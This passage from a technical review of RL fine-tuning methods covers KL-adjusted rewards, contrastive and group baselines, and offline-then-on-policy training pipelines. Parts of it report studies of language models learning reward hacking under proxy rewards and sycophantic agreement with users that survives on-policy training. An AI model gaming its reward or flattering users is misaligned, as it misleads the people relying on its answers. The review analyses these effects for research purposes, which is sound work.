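The left side is the KL-adjusted reward of a response, written $R_\pi(x,y)$ when π replaces $\pi^*$. The right side is the optimal soft value, the highest score any policy can achieve on the prompt after subtracting the KL penalty. This value doesn't depend on the response, so every response has the same KL-adjusted reward under the optimal policy.

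If the reference policy produces each of the three example responses a third of the time and β = 0.5, the optimal policy produces them with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the optimal soft value is 0.65. The best response gets a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.35, because it is more likely under the optimal policy than under the reference policy. The worst gets a reward of 0 and a bonus of 0.65, because it is less likely.

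Training can therefore look for the optimal policy by making the KL-adjusted rewards equal, using responses from any source that gives every response some probability. Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, do this with pairs of responses. For each pair, the update is

$$\big(R_\pi(x,y_1) - R_\pi(x,y_2)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

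Each response's baseline is the KL-adjusted reward of the other. The update shrinks to zero once the two adjusted rewards are equal, whereas an update based on raw rewards would keep pushing the responses' probabilities apart. If the current policy writes both responses, the method is the same as RLOO with two samples. Despite its name, the method differs from the contrastive rewards of Shen and colleagues, which use raw scores and never train on the baseline responses.

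The main illustration has three options with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1. It uses 10,000 pairs drawn from two fixed distributions that choose the worst option 70% and 90% of the time. With β = 0.5 and a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy picks the best option about 71% of the time. Contrastive Policy Gradient found this policy. Ordinary policy gradient without a baseline made the starting policy worse. When the baseline was the current policy's exact average reward, which a critic normally tries to estimate, policy gradient improved the starting policy but settled on the wrong one. IPO also missed the optimum because it learns from preferences, which don't record the size of the reward gap.

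Flet-Berliac and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, treating the learned reward as the truth. This kind of test measures how well a method raises a given score, but it can't detect reward hacking. According to *Command A* (2025), a report on a Cohere language model, the model's developers used the method mostly for offline and on-policy training.

AGRO, short for Any-Generation Reward Optimization, extends the idea from pairs to groups. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, minimise the variance of the KL-adjusted rewards of responses to the same prompt. For $n$ stored responses, the update is

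$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Big(R_\pi(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_\pi(x,y_j)\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_i \mid x)$$

The baseline is the average KL-adjusted reward of the other responses in the group. It changes throughout training because the policy's probabilities change, even though the responses and their raw scores stay fixed.

A more familiar design subtracts the average raw reward and adds the gradient of the KL penalty as a separate term. In a small simulation with responses from the reference policy, AGRO reached the optimal policy and this design did not.

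Tang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on competition maths with four responses per problem. In the offline test, the starting model wrote all the responses. Training without a KL penalty eventually made the model worse. AGRO peaked higher than the design with the separate KL term and was also ahead after the same number of passes over the data. When the team replaced only half of the on-policy responses with older ones, the two methods performed about the same, so the choice between them seems to matter most when the data are far out of date.

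AGRO also has an on-policy version, which accounts for how changing the policy changes the responses it generates. It raised test accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 4 for ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty. The researchers caution that AGRO can still become unstable when the responses are very different from the current policy's.

### Which updates leave the optimal policy unchanged?

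Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, asked how much freedom a developer has in designing such updates. Their analysis covers updates of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\omega(y)\,\big(R(y)-b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $R$ is the raw or KL-adjusted reward, $b$ depends only on the prompt and the current policy, and ω gives each response a weight. They require the optimal policy to be stationary, meaning that once training reaches it, the average update is zero. An update that fails this test would move a perfect policy away from the optimum.

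With a KL penalty, only two designs pass. The weights can be importance weights for whole responses, up to a constant factor for each prompt, or the baseline at the optimal policy can equal the optimal soft value. The reason takes only a line of algebra. Since every KL-adjusted reward equals $V^*_\beta(x)$ at the optimal policy, the update there is

$$\big(V^*_\beta(x) - b\big)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\omega(y)\,\nabla\log\pi^*(y \mid x)\big]$$

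Either the bracketed factor in front is zero, or the weights have to turn the average over μ's responses into an average over the optimal policy's responses, in which a constant multiplier cancels.

Without a KL penalty, only whole-response weights are left. The optimal policy then produces only the highest-scoring responses, and every lower-scoring stored response needs a weight of zero unless its reward equals the baseline. No baseline can equal all of those rewards at once.

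The rule fails wherever a cap on the weights would apply at the optimal policy. The analysis doesn't cover per-token ratios, which PPO and GRPO use, because these ratios give different weights to different parts of a response.

Once the policy is optimal, the group mean of the KL-adjusted rewards equals the optimal soft value, whichever policy generated the responses. A developer can therefore use the soft value as a baseline without calculating it separately. Cao and colleagues show that subtracting this mean amounts to minimising the variance of the KL-adjusted rewards, as AGRO does. They describe the resulting update as a variant of GRPO. It differs from GRPO in the importance ratio, the normalisation and the way the KL penalty enters.

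Stationarity is necessary but not sufficient, because an update can leave the optimal policy unchanged and still fail to reach it from another policy. The argument for the group mean also assumes that the model's tokens determine what comes next. This is true when a model writes an answer by itself, but not when an agent uses search or other tools whose results vary by chance, because the same model tokens can then earn different rewards.

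### Lowering the baseline as pessimism

The group mean makes the optimal policy stationary, but with limited data training may still favour a policy that the data say little about. Cao and colleagues prove a guarantee for the plain group mean only if the data cover every candidate policy. Under a few further assumptions, its shortfall from the optimum is at most of the order

$$(H+B)\sqrt{\frac{(1+C_{\text{all}})\,\log(|\Pi|/\zeta)}{n}}$$

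Here $n$ is the number of prompts, $H$ is the number of tokens in a response, $B$ bounds the size of the KL adjustments, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and ζ is the chance that the guarantee fails. $C_{\text{all}}$ measures coverage for the candidate policy that the data cover worst, so it can be very large for a language model.

Setting the baseline a constant $\delta$ below the group mean adds $\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)]$ to the update. This term trains the policy to imitate all the stored responses, good and bad. Yao and colleagues had already rewritten asymmetric REINFORCE this way, as ordinary REINFORCE plus imitation of an older policy.

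Cao and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, minimising the variance together with this imitation loss solves a game between the policy and an imaginary opponent. The opponent chooses a reward model that makes the policy look as bad as possible compared with μ, at a cost for disagreeing with the stored rewards. The policy then has to do well under that reward model. This is pessimism, because a response unlike anything in the data could have a low reward without contradicting the data. The shortfall against any comparison policy π is then at most of the order

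$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big(C_\pi + (H+B)^2\log\frac{N}{\zeta}\Big)$$

where $N$ measures the variety of candidate policies. Only the coverage of π itself, $C_\pi$, appears.

The bound is too loose to use for estimating how much data a developer needs. The analysis allows a reward of up to 1 per token, so the maximum reward for a 500-token response is 500. Even without $B$ and the logarithm, the second term falls below 500 only with more than 250,000 prompts.

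In the proof, δ is $(m-1)/(2m\sqrt n)$ for $n$ prompts with $m$ responses each. For 10,000 prompts with eight responses each, δ is about 0.004, far below the 0.1 that worked for Arnal and colleagues. Unlike the proof, their experiments used no KL penalty and repeatedly refreshed the data, but the gap means developers still have to find a good δ by experiment.

The proof also assumes that the set of candidate policies includes certain blends of any two of its members. Huang, Zhan and colleagues say that language models don't meet a similar assumption, convexity. Cao and colleagues' main results are theoretical, so they don't show how much it matters in practice if the blending assumption fails.

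The analysis has a further gap for RLHF because it treats the stored rewards as correct, and its pessimism concerns responses that the data don't contain. If a stored response has an undeservedly high score, the imaginary opponent is pushed to reproduce that score. Lowering the baseline can still limit the damage by keeping the policy closer to the data, as in the three-response example, but it can't identify the mistake. The language-model experiments with asymmetric REINFORCE, TOPR and AGRO all used maths answers that a program could check, so they don't test whether a lower baseline protects against wrong rewards either.

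### Contrastive rewards on stored responses

These results matter for combining the two proposals by using contrastive rewards in offline training. Shen and colleagues use the average raw reward of SFT responses as their baseline. That choice can't change the optimal policy in their on-policy method, but it generally does when training uses stored responses without importance weights.

Without a KL penalty, the result depends on how the stored responses compare with the SFT model's. If the SFT model wrote them, the baseline is an estimate of their average reward, which is the threshold above which asymmetric REINFORCE becomes unstable. An average of only five samples will be above that threshold on many prompts and below it on others. The baseline would be safely below the dataset's average reward if the stored responses were better than the SFT model's, and above it if they were worse.

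When the reward includes the KL penalty, the correct baseline at the optimum is the optimal soft value. This is higher than the average raw reward of reference responses unless they all score the same. For the question about red wine, the five SFT responses scored 2.0 on average. If they were the only possible responses and equally likely, the optimal soft value at β = 0.1 would be 2.35.

The error at least makes the policy more cautious than the optimal one. In the three-response example with β = 0.5, a fixed baseline at the raw average of 0.5 leads to probabilities of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, compared with 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for the optimal policy. But the developer doesn't control how cautious the policy is, which varies across prompts with the spread of the scores.

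A safer adaptation would store several scored responses to each prompt and use the mean of their KL-adjusted rewards as the baseline, lowered by a small constant if coverage is poor. The raw scores and the reference policy's probabilities could still be computed once, before training. The current policy's probabilities would have to be recomputed at each update by running the model on the stored responses, but without generating new ones.

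## What happens when offline training is followed by on-policy training?

Developers often train a model on stored preference pairs first, usually with DPO, and then continue with on-policy reinforcement learning. In the one open report that compares all the combinations, using both stages gave a better average score than using either alone. However, faults from the offline stage can carry over into the on-policy stage. According to a 2026 experiment, a more cautious offline stage also makes later reward hacking worse.

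### Why the offline stage comes first

An on-policy method can reinforce only what the policy already writes. In GRPO, for example, the policy might write a group of eight answers to a maths problem and learn by comparing them. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 tries, only 0.8% of groups contain a correct answer, and the policy learns nothing from the rest. If an offline stage first raises the success rate to 1 in 10, 57% of groups contain one. Zhao and colleagues describe many training pipelines as using stored responses to make useful behaviour likely enough for the policy to produce, and on-policy training to correct the mistakes that appear when the model writes its own responses.

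The offline stage also takes little compute. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a set of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, compared DPO with PPO on the same prompts. PPO took about 28 hours on two servers and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much server time. PPO's average score was similar or slightly lower, though it had not been tuned much.

How much of the offline stage survives depends partly on the reference policy in the second stage. If the second stage uses the offline-trained policy as its reference and both stages reach their optimum, the formula for the optimal policy applies twice:

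$$\pi_{\text{final}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1(x,y)}{\beta_1} + \frac{r_2(x,y)}{\beta_2}\Big)$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward implied by the stored preferences and $r_2$ is the reward in the on-policy stage. Errors that the two rewards share add up. If both overrate a padded answer by half a point and β is 0.1 in both stages, the first stage multiplies the odds of that answer over its shorter rival by about 148, and the two stages together multiply them by about 22,000. If the second stage uses the SFT model as its reference instead, the $r_1$ term disappears, and the offline stage affects only how training reaches the optimum. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, so some of the offline stage's effect can remain with either reference.

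### Two open recipes

*Tulu 3* used SFT, then DPO, then PPO on maths problems and instructions whose results a program could check. The PPO stage raised the average benchmark score only slightly, from 64.4 to 64.8 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 75.9 to 76.0 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The gains were larger on the skills it targeted, and the smaller model's accuracy on school maths rose from 84.3% to 87.6%.

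The developers also tried skipping DPO. On school maths, PPO reached the same training reward from the SFT model as from the DPO model, but the policy trained from the SFT model moved further from its starting point. Starting from the stronger model usually gave better test results. When the developers weakened the KL penalty, policies moved further and their average scores usually fell, even though a program computed the rewards. Adding a reward model's scores to the program's rewards made the results worse.

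*Olmo 3* (2025), from the same institute, kept this order but used a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty in the last stage. Programs checked the answers on maths, code and precise instructions, and a language model judged the chat responses. The table shows average scores for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with and without each stage.

| | Without on-policy training | With on-policy training |
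|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points when no on-policy training followed it and 2.2 points when it did, so the two stages mostly taught the model different things. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence. On following precise instructions, DPO lowered the score from 77.9 to 75.9, and on-policy training then raised it to 82.3. On a coding benchmark, DPO raised the score from 67.8 to 75.1, and on-policy training then lowered it to 73.4.

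The last stage can also undo some of what DPO achieved. During that stage, the 32-billion-parameter chat model, Olmo 3.1 Instruct, improved from 86.6 to 93.4 on a maths benchmark, but its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 69.7% to 59.8%.

### Whose responses go into the offline pairs?

The earlier comparisons suggest that stored pairs work best when they resemble what the model would write. *Tulu 3* tested this on one set of prompts by comparing pairs in which both responses came from other models with pairs in which one response came from Tulu's own SFT model. Including the model's own responses improved the average score after DPO, but the report shows the gain only in a chart and doesn't state its size. The final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model had 271,409 pairs, of which the developers labelled only 19,444 (7%) as on-policy.

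*Olmo 3* relied on other models' responses. For most chat pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, or else GPT-4.1 picked the best and worst responses from a pool of models. The table shows the average scores of the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model after DPO on different pairs.

| Preference pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
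| Data from the previous model, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| New pool of stronger models, judged by GPT | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Both of the last two sources | 60.4 |

Using stronger models to write the responses didn't help until the developers also made the rejected responses worse. The contrast between preferred and rejected responses also mattered for the reasoning model. Its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5 when it was trained to imitate Qwen3 32B's responses, but rose to 72.9 when it was instead trained to prefer them to Qwen3 0.6B's.

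These results don't contradict the case for using a model's own responses, because no source in the table consists only of Olmo's own responses. Qwen's responses may also have been fairly similar to ones the reasoning model had already been trained on, since its SFT data included many responses from QwQ-32B, a related model.

When the training responses come from a single pair of models, the policy can learn incidental differences in their styles instead of differences in quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tried several such pairs with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and found consistently low performance. A more varied set of models makes it harder for the policy to rely on superficial features.

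### Faults that survive the second stage

On-policy training does not reliably remove what a model learned offline. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B sycophantically agreed with users after each training stage. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the on-policy stage. Training only on the Qwen pairs produced more of this behaviour than training only on the GPT-judged pairs. Rewards from a program that checks maths answers do not train the model to stop agreeing with users in conversation.

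The offline model with the best scores is not always the best starting point for on-policy training, either. Olmo's developers found that preferred responses tended to be longer than rejected ones, so DPO made the chat model wordier. They limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs. This lowered the model's benchmark scores after DPO, especially in maths, but the model did better after on-policy training. Runs that started from the higher-scoring, wordier model tended to become unstable or get worse earlier. The developers suggest that shorter responses made better use of the 8,000-token limit in the on-policy stage.

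Zhao and colleagues warn of a similar trade-off. An offline stage that is too weak gives on-policy training little to build on, but one that is too strong or too narrow can leave the model with behaviors that are hard to undo.

### Does a cautious offline stage make reward hacking worse?

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that using a larger β in DPO during the offline stage led to more reward hacking later. A larger β is supposed to keep the policy close to its reference, and therefore to responses that the reward model can judge.

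They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback, using β values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each of the three resulting models on-policy on school maths problems from GSM8K. The proxy reward was the average score from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, also trained on UltraFeedback, and the gold measure was the share of correct final answers. They divided each measure by the size of its starting value, then subtracted gold from proxy to get the gap between them. Total hacking damage was the area under this gap over the run, counting only where the gap was positive.

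The damage rose from 31.1 at the lowest β to 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest. Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied, that the reward models' scores for these responses differ more, and that training exploits the differences.

Their measurements give this explanation little support. The entropy of the policies' word choices, a measure of variety, was 0.81–0.82 at all three values of β, and it rose slightly in the most cautious policy during on-policy training. They state that entropy falls as β rises, but they derive the opposite in their appendix. The formula for the optimal policy also predicts that entropy rises with β in simple cases. For example, with three equally common responses and rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the best response gets 99% of the probability at β = 0.1 but only 67% at β = 0.5.

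Disagreement among the reward models rose with β, from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09, but it rose mostly between the two lower values of β, whereas the damage increased mostly between the two higher ones. The responses also moved closer to the reward models' training data as β rose, as the conventional argument for caution predicts.

The damage measure has a more serious problem. The gap was negative for most of the experiment, so accuracy had usually improved more than the proxy reward relative to its starting value. Sahoo and colleagues interpret the negative gap as a sign that the proxy overestimates performance, which reverses their own definition. In the run with the lowest β, the gap fell to −3 million, probably because the first accuracy measurement was exactly zero. In that case, the formula divides by a tiny constant, about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, and a later accuracy of 36% would give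 a gap of about −3 million. Because the total ignores negative gaps, any later measurement with correct answers would then count as no damage. The low damage in that run could therefore come from one unlucky measurement at the start.

The KL penalty in the on-policy stage also grows with β, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a cautious offline stage from that of a stronger penalty later. The experiment covered only three values of β, with no reported repeats. Three unrelated results would come out in increasing order one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation is weak evidence, despite a reported *p*-value below 0.05. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their fitted curve, which suggests keeping β below about 1.08, passes through three points by construction.

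No other published work seems to have repeated this test. *Olmo 3* offers indirect evidence against the proposed mechanism. Its DPO model had lower entropy than the SFT model, but it solved more competition maths problems when allowed several attempts and was a better starting point for on-policy training. But this comparison did not vary β, and a program provided the maths rewards. A fair test of the paradox would vary β only in the offline stage, repeat each run, and plot the proxy reward and accuracy separately.

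Lowering β in the meantime is not a safe response to the claim, because Rafailov and colleagues saw the early declines at looser KL settings during DPO itself.

### Should the baseline responses change between stages?

Shen and colleagues proposed a second round of training with contrastive rewards, in which the improved policy supplies the baseline responses, but they didn't test it. No later study with a learned reward model seems to have compared a second round with and without new baseline responses.

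Renewing only the baseline responses would mainly reduce noise, much of which PPO's critic already removes. It could also make the rescaling factor λ less stable. In the earlier example, the stored baselines averaged 0.5, and λ was 11 when the policy's lead was 0.05. Suppose the first round ends with a lead of 2. The new baselines average 2.5 and the lead returns to zero, so λ is 51 once the lead grows back to 0.05. With Shen and colleagues' KL coefficient of 0.05, the effective penalty would be only about 0.001. A developer who renews the baseline should therefore use a fixed reward scale.

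Renewing the reference policy has a larger effect, because it allows the policy to move further in each round. With the same reward and the same β, the optimum after $T$ rounds is

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Renewing the reference policy in each of $T$ rounds is the same as dividing β by $T$ in a single round, and it magnifies errors in the reward along with real differences in quality. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proves that, when the reward is reliable and its other assumptions hold, a single response from the final policy can come close to the quality of the best of several responses from the initial one, but longer runs need more accurate training in each round. Shen and colleagues don't say whether their second round would also renew the reference policy.

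Apart from the periodic resampling by Feng and colleagues, the closest experiments renew something slightly different from stored baseline scores. At every update, *Writing-Zero* (2025) picks one of the policy's latest responses at random and compares the others with it. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), the reward depends on how a response's probability under one model compares with its probability under a reference model. On maths benchmarks, using the policy that had just written the responses as the reference consistently worked better than using the fixed SFT model. This supports renewing the reference model for this type of reward, but it doesn't test stored baseline scores.

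None of these forms of renewal adds new information about what people want. To get that information, developers have to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model before the next round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies this procedure, using a large gold reward model in place of human labellers.

A developer who runs DPO before on-policy training with contrastive rewards has to choose which model's responses to use as the baseline. Responses sampled from the DPO model would match the policy's starting scores, whereas an SFT baseline would already be out of date because DPO has changed the policy.
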